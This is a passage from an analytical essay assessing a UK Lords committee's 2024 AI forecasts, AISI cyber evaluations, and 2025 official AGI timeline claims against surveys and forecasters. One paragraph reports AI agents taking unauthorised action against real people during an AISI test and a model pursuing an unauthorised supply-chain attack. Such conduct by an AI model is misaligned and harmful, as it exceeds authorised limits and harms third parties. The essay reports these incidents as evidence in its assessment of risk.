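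The peers called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

### The argument about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Companies can lobby for this, but the committee pointed out that it can also happen when officials lack technical knowledge, rely on a small group of private experts and absorb their assumptions. A government could adopt the industry's expectations about AGI this way without anyone acting in bad faith.

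Critics told the committee that this was already a danger in the debate about catastrophic risk. They argued that the firms with the most advanced closed models emphasise remote dangers, and that officials adopt the same concerns because they depend on those firms for expertise. They said the resulting rules would be expensive to follow or would restrict openly released models, making it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market, while problems such as copyright infringement and bias would get less attention.

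Several of those who made this argument stood to gain if officials accepted it. Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. OpenUK, which represents businesses that use open technology, raised similar concerns. The committee also quoted the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, which feared that large firms would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Neil Lawrence's interests are less clear, since his Cambridge chair is named after DeepMind.

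Google and Microsoft told the committee that powerful open models posed enough of a security risk to need more guardrails. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they had an interest in the matter. The peers recognised that some organisations might gain from exaggerating the risks and others from playing them down.

The committee didn't entirely escape the problem itself. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that releases open models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee then recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective". In a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, Stowell warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", which is almost exactly the Open Markets Institute's phrase. The advice may still be right, since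 the Competition and Markets Authority, which doesn't sell models, also favoured a mixture of open and closed ones. But officials evidently adopt witnesses' wording quite easily, even when they are on their guard.

The peers called the risk of capture "real and growing" but did not identify a decision that companies had swayed in their favour. They looked closely at Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before he became chair of the taskforce and had agreed to sell the relevant holdings. They said there was no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy.

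The committee proposed mostly practical safeguards. It wanted officials to measure how new policies affect competition, get more technical training, and publish draft technical standards for consultation. People appointed to prominent AI posts would have to confirm within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts of interest. The committee also wanted "red teaming", in which a group is assigned to attack a proposal before the government adopts it. Red teaming would be the most useful of these for forecasting, because somebody would have to argue against the industry's timeline or the sceptics' timeline.

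### What the committee's phrases meant

The committee described the size of a disaster using a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats. On that scale, a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The committee did not adopt a similar scale for probability, but it used several phrases from the UK probability yardstick, such as "realistic possibility" and "almost certain", and cited a government paper that included the yardstick. Readers can reasonably interpret these phrases as the yardstick defines them, although the committee never said it meant them so precisely.

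| Event | Committee's phrase | Chance on the yardstick | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop | "could reach" | None | Unclear |
| Open models outclass the best closed ones within three years | "unlikely" | About 25% to 35% | Has not happened |
| AI automates some of the work of developing models | "may occur" | None | Has happened |
| An unexpected, game-changing leap in solving real-world problems | "realistic possibility" | About 40% to just under 50% | Has happened, on most readings |
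| A catastrophe in Britain within three years | "not likely" | About 25% to 35%, if it means "unlikely" | Has not happened |
| An existential catastrophe within three years | "almost certain" not to happen | Up to about 5% | Has not happened |
| An existential catastrophe within ten years | "highly likely" not to happen | About 10% to 20% | Open until 2034 |

On the yardstick, the ten-year forecast contradicts the rest of its sentence in paragraph 154. The committee called the likelihood of an existential catastrophe, meaning a global threat to human life, a "remote chance", which is at most about 5%. But it also thought it "highly likely" that no such catastrophe would happen within ten years, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that one would. The risk over ten years can't be larger than the risk over all time. "Remote chance" does fit the three-year forecast, but nothing in the sentence limits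 it to three years.

The peers probably used "highly likely" in its everyday sense and meant something closer to certainty. They wrote as if the chance of a global disaster by 2034 was below 10%, calling worries about existential risk exaggerated and hoping that these would decline. If they had meant 10%, the cost-loss rule would have justified enormous spending on any precaution that worked.

The committee had little evidence on which to base a ten-year forecast. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models, told the peers he did not see a strong existential risk from such models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the models still could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he "could not say with any certainty" that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The peers also mentioned surveys that estimated a 10% chance of human-level intelligence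 by 2035. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which came out as the committee was finishing its report, estimated a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

The committee gave no date for AGI, and early AGI would not by itself make its ten-year forecast wrong. A straight line between the survey's two published points gives about a 24% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2034. If, for illustration, its arrival had a one in ten chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by then, the overall chance would be 2.4%, which is a remote chance on the yardstick. Someone could therefore expect AGI fairly soon and still agree with the committee.

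### Costs, open models and automation

The cost forecast came from Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. It is difficult to assess because developers rarely publish what a particular model cost, and it is unclear what the forecast cost includes. Epoch also told the committee that renting the computing power to train a model might cost $40 million to $100 million at the time, while building and maintaining the infrastructure would cost $300 million to $600 million. The forecast implied that costs would rise to between 6 and 75 times the rental figure, but it could have meant no increase from the infrastructure figure.

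The forecast about open models has held up. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint test with its American counterpart, AISI also found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. These comparisons cover only one field, while the committee had a broad set of tests in mind, but they are consistent with its forecast.

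The forecast was less reassuring than it sounded. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available to anyone, without safeguards that the developer can enforce. The peers warned that nobody can recall an open model after its release, and they wanted the institute to find ways to track such models.

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, so it had automated some of the work of building AI. The committee deserves credit for raising this possibility and for noting that it could speed up development significantly, but its wording, "may occur", was compatible with almost any outcome.

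### The cyber evaluation of December 2026

The committee expected language models to make existing cyber attacks easier and cheaper over the three years, with minor to moderate effects. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group had told it that the models offered efficiency and lower barriers to entry rather than game-changing leaps. The committee also listed much more destructive cyber tools among the possible catastrophic risks, but wrote that the necessary abilities did not yet seem to exist, though sudden advances could not be ruled out.

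AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is the best evidence of what happened next. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers can safely watch an attack. In April 2026, a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

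AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test did not show what a member of the public could make them do. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Even so, AISI called the result evidence of a "rapid advance" since April.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". AISI had also underestimated the general rate of progress, which it measures partly by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber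 tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. This raised the implied growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Later models exceeded the faster trend too.

These results strongly suggest that an unexpected leap in ability has occurred, although a simulation arguably doesn't count as the "real-world problems" the committee specified. The committee had put the chance of such a leap just below even, which looks sensible now. Its warning that cyber abilities might advance suddenly has also held up better than its prediction of minor to moderate effects might suggest. That prediction was about harm, whereas AISI measured ability.

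The result also complicates the committee's complaint about priorities, because the government learned how capable these models were from the institute that the peers thought was absorbing too much attention. If the government had waited for harm before building the institute, it would have had to rely on the developers' own claims. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

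### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

By December 2026 Britain had not suffered an AI catastrophe on the committee's scale. With two months of the three-year forecast period left, the forecast that one was "not likely" will probably prove correct. That would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. If one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and another at 3%, three years without one would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.97/0.70). A reader who began by trusting them equally would then be about 58% confident in the lower figure.

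The risk may also have changed during the three years. The peers said their forecast could need revising as the next generation of models became clearer and open models spread, and both have happened. If the recent lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was already testing in September 2026, an open model with similar cyber abilities would appear in the first half of 2027, around or shortly after the end of the committee's three years. The lag may be longer, since AISI cautioned that its comparison was not a prediction of whether open models would match the most recent jumps.

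The committee cited evidence from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the government and the Royal Academy of Engineering to support its forecast that catastrophes were less likely within three years. It therefore relied partly on large AI companies for reassurance, even though it had warned the government about relying on their claims of danger. The companies' evidence may have been accurate, but they had an obvious interest in being allowed to continue their work.

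The three-year existential forecast was an easy one, because hardly anyone expected such a catastrophe by early 2027. The committee had listed loss of control among its threats, meaning a highly capable machine pursuing its own objectives, and there is some new evidence about how control could fail. During one of AISI's own cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. These incidents were far from a global threat to life, but they make it harder to regard loss of control as purely speculative.

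Four of the committee's forecasts use a yardstick phrase and have a likely outcome: those on open models, the leap in ability, and catastrophic and existential risk within three years. If we take the middle of each probability range and read "not likely" as "unlikely", their average Brier score is about 0.12. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That is respectable, but four forecasts are too few to show good judgment, and the existential one was almost impossible to get wrong.

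### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Donelan agreed that language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. She accepted that some binding rules for developers of the most capable models would eventually be necessary, but did not want to "rush to regulate" before the government understood the risks. Her department gave no probability for a catastrophe and neither accepted nor disputed the committee's ten-year forecast.

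The committee had asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how AI might lead to a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. The government described a new AI risk register that would cover catastrophic risks, but did not promise to publish any warning signs. Without them, it is hard to know when a judgment of "not likely" needs to change.

Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee about "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". Her strongest criticism was of the government's work on copyright, which she called "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

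In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan responded to the concern about regulatory capture. She said the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the institute's researchers and engineers had experience from leading AI companies. This only partly answered the concern. Officials who can test a model themselves no longer have to rely on its developer's claims, but staff who come from the industry may bring its assumptions with them. Her April letter had also cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign that the government's strategy was working, though a committee worried about capture might have seen that praise as a sign of industry influence.

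The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, four months after Labour took office. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell said the committee's overall assessment "looks sound" and that AI would not cause societal collapse. She thought the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. But she also noted that models had advanced hugely in mathematics and reasoning within a few months and could increasingly work on their own, and she again asked for better early warning of catastrophic risks.

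Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, was less reassured by its forecasts. He agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said the risk still "needs a regulatory response". He told the House that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than any existing ones. He compared AI to medicine and defence, where governments put safeguards on development in advance.

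Knight's argument is stronger than the committee's on this point, because even a correct three-year forecast covers less time than a government may need to prepare. The committee had heard from Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, that the EU had begun work on its AI legislation in 2019 and that the law would not take effect until around 2025.

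## Early 2025: officials speak of AGI within a few years

In the six months after the Lords debate, a former White House adviser and the President of the European Commission spoke publicly of human-level AI arriving within a few years. Evidence of their reasons comes mainly from a podcast interview and a freedom of information request.

### Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein

On 4 March 2025, The New York Times released *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a conversation between its columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had already left the White House. In the introduction, Klein said that people at AI labs, researchers who followed their work and former White House officials had been telling him that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term. Buchanan was one of those who had contacted him.

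The episode's title is misleading, because Buchanan no longer spoke for any government and the most specific dates were Klein's. Klein talked about a transformative technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame", which means between March 2027 and March 2028, before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, so an arrival in late 2029 would fit his forecast but not Klein's.

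Buchanan told Klein that the Biden administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive only after the administration left office. He called the export controls on chips "robustly good" because they bought time, and he hoped the AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Britain's, would help the next administration manage the technology.

Klein complained that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was about to arrive, then became vague about what to do. He pointed out that the administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies for little more than their safety data. Buchanan replied that officials needed "intellectual humility". He said someone could extend the lines on a graph and conclude that AGI was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

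That is a good reason not to pass detailed laws for a technology nobody has seen, but it doesn't justify lacking contingency plans, which officials write when they don't know what will happen. A government could plan separately for sudden job losses, the theft of a powerful model and a loss of control without deciding which was most likely. Klein's complaint is therefore a persuasive criticism of the preparation, though it has no bearing on whether the forecast was right.

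Others disputed the forecast itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that there was "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He listed four abilities that AI systems still lacked, including applying abstract rules reliably to unfamiliar cases and keeping track of facts about individuals without inventing any. As an example, he cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini often failed to multiply very long numbers. Marcus had published the same list in a 2001 book. He thought researchers were very unlikely to solve all four problems within three years, having found no principled solution to any of them in almost 25.

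The strength of this argument depends on whether the four problems are separate. Suppose researchers had a one-in-three chance of solving each by early 2028. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all four is 1/81, or about 1%, which fits Marcus's "almost zero". If they are symptoms of a single weakness, one advance could fix them all, and the chance stays near 33%. Someone who trusts scaling could also doubt that a principled solution is necessary. GPT-3 was much better at three-digit addition than smaller versions, although nobody had solved arithmetic in principle, and a system that seldom makes mistakes may be good enough for most jobs.

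Marcus also argued that the industry had a vested interest in making people think AGI was imminent, and that it had fooled many officials who were not technical experts. Klein had chosen Buchanan partly because he was "not connected to an A.I. lab". That removes the most obvious financial motive, but a White House adviser can still learn about unreleased models only from the companies that build them, or from tests those companies allow. Buchanan said his method was to extend trends, which outsiders can check. This supports a forecast better than an executive's word does, although concluding that the trends lead to AGI still requires the inference that Marcus rejected.

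Marcus exaggerated when he wrote that policies such as the chip controls rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near. In 2022, the Commerce Department justified the controls by citing military uses and human rights abuses in China, not AGI.

### The AI Continent plan

On 9 April 2025, five weeks after the interview, EU officials included AGI in a formal strategy, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). They wrote that models had progressed in two years from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents, and that this trend would continue. They expected the next generation to bring a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities". They gave no date or probability and cited no source for this forecast, although the plan has footnotes for many less important claims.

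The forecast appears in the section on "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models, and supported a request for money to build them. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, compared with up to 25,000 in the EU's best existing machines for AI.

The Commission wrote that the gigafactories would train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", apparently without anyone checking the figure closely. DeepMind's Chinchilla used 20 tokens of text for each parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, and training it would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations. Even if 100,000 processors each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a generous assumption for 2025, training would take about 380 years. Designs that use only a small share of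 the parameters for each token can greatly reduce this time. The Commission may have had such designs in mind, but it did not explain the figure.

Two researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, welcomed the European Commission's AI plan as "bold, urgent, and refreshingly focused" (Juijn and Janků, *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*). PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, thought the Commission saw the EU as a potential leader in a global race to AGI but was mostly repeating earlier initiatives (*European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"*, 2025).

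The day after the launch, Shrishak (2025), in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, accused the Commission of taking its forecast and vocabulary from the industry. He noted that a group whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had popularised the term "frontier model". He also objected that the Commission had ignored "frugal" AI, which uses less computing power and less but better data. The lack of a source for the forecast is a more serious fault than the borrowed vocabulary, because nobody outside the Commission could tell why it expected a leap towards AGI.

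### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen made her remark about AI on 20 May, while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. She said the current budget dated from 2019 and 2020 and that less than 4% of it was flexible. Officials now expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, she said, and nobody could yet know "where innovation will lead us" over the life of the next budget. She then turned to floods and heatwaves, which also come without warning.

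She was therefore using a confident forecast to argue that forecasts are unreliable. She needed only the weaker claim that expectations about AI had changed a great deal since 2020, which was true. When the Commission defended her in November, it relied on this weaker claim instead. Its spokesperson told RTÉ that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should not be tied to forecasts five or ten years old.

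This is a sound defence of the budget proposal. If nobody knows how AI will develop, a flexible budget is useful whether AGI arrives in 2026 or 2060, so an error in von der Leyen's date would have done the proposal little harm. But it does not defend the date itself. A speechwriter could have avoided the problem by writing that some people in the industry now expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year or two.

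### British ministers

British ministers used vaguer language in Parliament. Introducing the government's AI plan on 13 January 2025, Peter Kyle told MPs that AI was no longer the stuff of science-fiction films (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In September an MP reminded Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, that he had warned about losing control of AGI, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*. The following month, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered a written question about "transformative AI" by saying that AI was developing "at an extraordinary pace".

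Kyle's comparison with science fiction and Narayan's "extraordinary pace" are too vague to judge as forecasts. Kyle's prediction of AGI before the 2029 election is much easier to judge, but it is much weaker evidence of government policy because his colleagues did not have to agree to it.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, ethics and sociology. They also asked the Commission to assess future claims about AI rigorously and to make sure it had independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. More than 200 people had signed within a week.

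The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which published the letter, had learned from the Commission that von der Leyen's claim was based on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). They argued that von der Leyen had damaged Europe's reputation as a source of reliable science by repeating such statements without independent checks.

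This is a strong objection to how the Commission chose its evidence, but the signatories' complaint that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof" is weaker. No forecast of a new technology can have a formal proof, including a forecast that AGI is far away. According to CADE's summary, the signatories also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That went too far. There were relevant data, such as AI's gold-medal performance at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the dispute was about how much they showed.

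The letter's long list of signatories is good evidence that many experts doubted the claim. It can't show what share did, because people who agreed with von der Leyen had no reason to sign.

### Can an interested source be right?

All three executives stood to gain from the belief that AGI was near. Anthropic and OpenAI needed investors to pay for larger models. Huang's interest was more direct. Shrishak expected the gigafactories to buy their processors from Nvidia, and each of the five would need more than 100,000. Huang also had influence outside Brussels. Shrishak and Birhane point out that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, endorsed Huang in a speech and said in it that machines already surpassed human intelligence.

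These interests make the executives' forecasts weaker evidence, but not necessarily wrong. If each statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, as in the earlier illustration, three independent statements would have a combined ratio of about 1.7 and raise a 10% estimate to 16%. The increase should be smaller here because the statements were not independent. The executives had similar incentives, and Nvidia's sales depended on companies like the other two.

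Von der Leyen said "we expect", which implies a probability above 50%. Moving from 10% to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9, so even if the three statements had been independent, each would have had to be about twice as likely if AGI was near as if it wasn't. Someone could believe that, since the executives had seen unreleased models. But the Commission would then need a way to tell inside knowledge from salesmanship, such as testing the models itself or asking people who had tested them.

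A defender of the executives could point out that AI companies have not always said AGI was near. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow did not say so in his 2016 response to the White House, although his company could already have benefited from getting officials excited. If the industry's message changed as its models improved, that is some evidence of real progress. The argument is weaker because the money at stake has also grown, and because Goodfellow was a researcher, not a chief executive.

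The Commission could also have found similar dates from a source with less of a stake in AI. In early 2020, while the EU was negotiating its current budget, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. By March 2023 it was January 2026. That is almost exactly the change von der Leyen described, although surveys of researchers gave much later dates. AI's performance in 2026 can settle whether her claim was true, but even if it was, three executives were a poor source for a forecast in 2025.

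A much fuller assessment was possible. For *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), researchers from RAND Europe, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities reviewed about 300 documents between July and November 2025. They compared existing forecasts and checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms was likely to stop progress. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and found it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They presented this as a serious possibility to plan for.

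Juijn and Janků had praised the AI Continent plan in April, but they and their co-authors now found that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI, partly because its institutions had only a limited ability to follow the most advanced AI. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare. People who took AGI seriously and the letter's signatories, who thought the claim was hype, therefore both wanted the Commission to have better expertise of its own.

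Two other episodes suggest that weak sourcing was a wider problem. In a speech, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI was increasing the number of patents in materials science. The news site Science|Business found that an article the Commission cited in support did not discuss AI's effect on patents, and quoted several scientists who were sceptical of large technology firms' claims. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to a request for documents included at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission answered that people always oversaw its staff's use of AI. Neither episode concerned AGI, but both make it more plausible that a striking claim could reach the president's speech without a careful check.

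### What talk of AGI displaces

Several critics worried more about what governments neglect while they talk about AGI than about whether they have the date wrong. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could supposedly solve everything takes priority over every other goal. It gave the example of Eric Schmidt, who had played down data centres' harm to the climate. In its account, he argued that people were badly organised to solve climate change and that AGI had a better chance.

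Salvaggio calls this kind of postponement "generality debt". Officials put off hard decisions about energy or public services in the hope that a future general system will make them easier, and the unsolved problems pile up. If AGI then comes late or works poorly, the delay harms the public. Salvaggio also objects that few people outside the field help decide what AI is for. Labour unions, for instance, have had little say in discussions of AGI, although most of its developers expect it to transform work.

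The AI Now Institute makes the related point that governments tend to treat technologists as experts on hospitals and schools when the subject is AGI, even though nurses know how a hospital works and parents know what face recognition would mean for a school. This criticism is persuasive whether or not AGI is near, since a government expecting rapid automation would need to know more about hospitals and schools.

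The institute also thought that AGI gave governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affected people's lives. Klein held the opposite view of AGI's timing, but he also thought officials were doing too little, in his case about the AGI they expected. Some measures would have helped with both concerns, such as compulsory testing of powerful models before hospitals or employers used them.

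The institute cited the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, hoping for broad advances in AI and fearing that Japan would dominate the field. It failed, and the institute saw a parallel in the programme's reliance on more data and computing power. The precedent shows that a government can waste a great deal of money on an exciting forecast. It is less useful for judging the forecasts of 2025, because researchers in the 1980s had no measurements comparable to the later scaling laws.

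The cost of hype in Europe is hard to establish, because much of the spending would probably have happened anyway. Shrishak and Birhane cite about €7 million over three years for the Commission's in-house AI tool, and nearly €200 million for cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. An organisation might pay for both without any view about AGI, and most of the cloud spending came before officials talked about AGI so confidently. The gigafactories are a better example, since the Commission used its AGI forecast to justify them.

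Even there, officials probably did not act on the forecast. A year after the plan's launch, the EU had 19 of its smaller "AI factories", but the gigafactories were still at the planning stage, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. If the Commission had really expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, it would have known that the gigafactories could not be ready in time. It seems more likely that officials wanted the computing power for economic reasons and added AGI to strengthen the case.

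## The official dates of 2025 against forecasters, surveys and measured capability

In the spring of 2025, officials could check a date for AGI against sources other than chief executives. Metaculus pooled forecasts from anyone who registered, and AI Impacts had surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), published a survey of its community in a report on the future of AI research. In April, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained the estimates behind it in *Timelines Forecast* and added those of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

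The table lists the official dates next to these forecasts. Where forecasters gave probabilities, it gives the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Source | What the forecast was about | Who made it | When | Date or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | AI that approaches human reasoning (undefined) | Commission President, relying on three chief executives | May 2025 | 2026 |
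| AI Continent plan | A leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities" | European Commission | April 2025 | Next generation of models, no year |
| Kyle | AGI | British technology secretary | About 2025 | Before the 2029 election |
| Buchanan | Transformative AI, loosely defined | Former White House adviser | March 2025 | Probably before 2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes a set of tests, including SAT mathematics | Users of the site | March 2023 and 2026 | January 2026, then September 2027 |
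| Metaculus, general AI | A stronger version that also has physical skills | Users of the site | March 2023 and 2026 | October 2031, then November 2030 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | A "superhuman coder", which is not AGI | Two authors and three FutureSearch forecasters | April 2025 | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland), 2033 (FutureSearch) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
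| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same survey | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AAAI | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | Up to 475 respondents | March 2025 | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely, no date |

The Metaculus medians date from before and after the period. The median for general AI moved by less than a year between March 2023 and 2026, so it was probably in the early 2030s in mid-2025 too. The researchers' dates were already old. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked an online forum for something more recent, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied on 30 July that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

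### How much of the gap is about definitions

Von der Leyen's date is 21 years earlier than the researchers' date for machines that can do every task. But the same researchers' answer shifted by 69 years when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks, so the wording of the question can affect the date more than the choice of forecaster does.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for a nearly identical question. Part of the gap may come from the later date of the survey, and part from the way the organisers recruited, mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. The forecasters were hardly representative of the field, since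 three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The superhuman coder is harder to compare with AGI, because its definition is stricter in one way and much looser in others. A company would have to be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy would have to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. But the system would not need to decide which experiments were worth doing or have any skill outside AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic expected such a system to speed up AI progress substantially, which is why people who care about AGI pay attention to the date. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031.

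The title *AI 2027* also made the forecasters sound more confident than they were. All their overall medians fell after 2027. In their models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but a long tail of later dates can still put the median later. Lifland's 80% range for the coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

### What the AAAI survey can and can't support

Sceptics soon cited AAAI's 76% figure in reply to the companies. Salvaggio used it, as did the news agency AFP in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* presents the figure as 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed.

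The 76% may be based on only some of the survey's respondents, because AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions about. Reasoning was chosen by 55%, and robots and other "embodied" AI by 31%. If the questions on AGI attracted similar shares, the 76% is a share of between 150 and 260 people, all of whom chose the topic. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, compared with 19% for corporate research.

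That mix matters because a researcher's opinion of current methods may influence where they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If he is right, a mostly academic sample will be more sceptical than the field as a whole, and a sample of company staff would be more optimistic. A government that consulted only one of these groups would get a skewed answer even if everyone answered honestly.

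A bigger limitation is that the question set no date, so someone could doubt scaling and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within five years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, left that possibility open when he told AFP that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). On the reasoning questions, 62% of AAAI respondents thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Someone with that view would naturally answer "unlikely" about scaling, regardless of when they expected AGI.

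Salvaggio also cites the 77% of respondents who prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. This is a preference about research priorities, and someone who expected AGI the following year could share it. The survey is good evidence that the companies' confidence in scaling was a minority view among mostly academic researchers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AGI would arrive in 2026, 2029 or 2047.

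### METR's time horizons

All the forecasts so far are opinions. In March 2025, two months before von der Leyen's speech, the research organisation METR published a measurement of how quickly AI was improving at practical work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated each model's time horizon, and a later revision of the paper added OpenAI's model o3. Their method has five steps:

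1. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research. The easiest, such as picking out the file that contains a certain kind of program, takes a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt counts for less. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length.
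3. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times and marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which it reaches 50%. That length is the model's time horizon.
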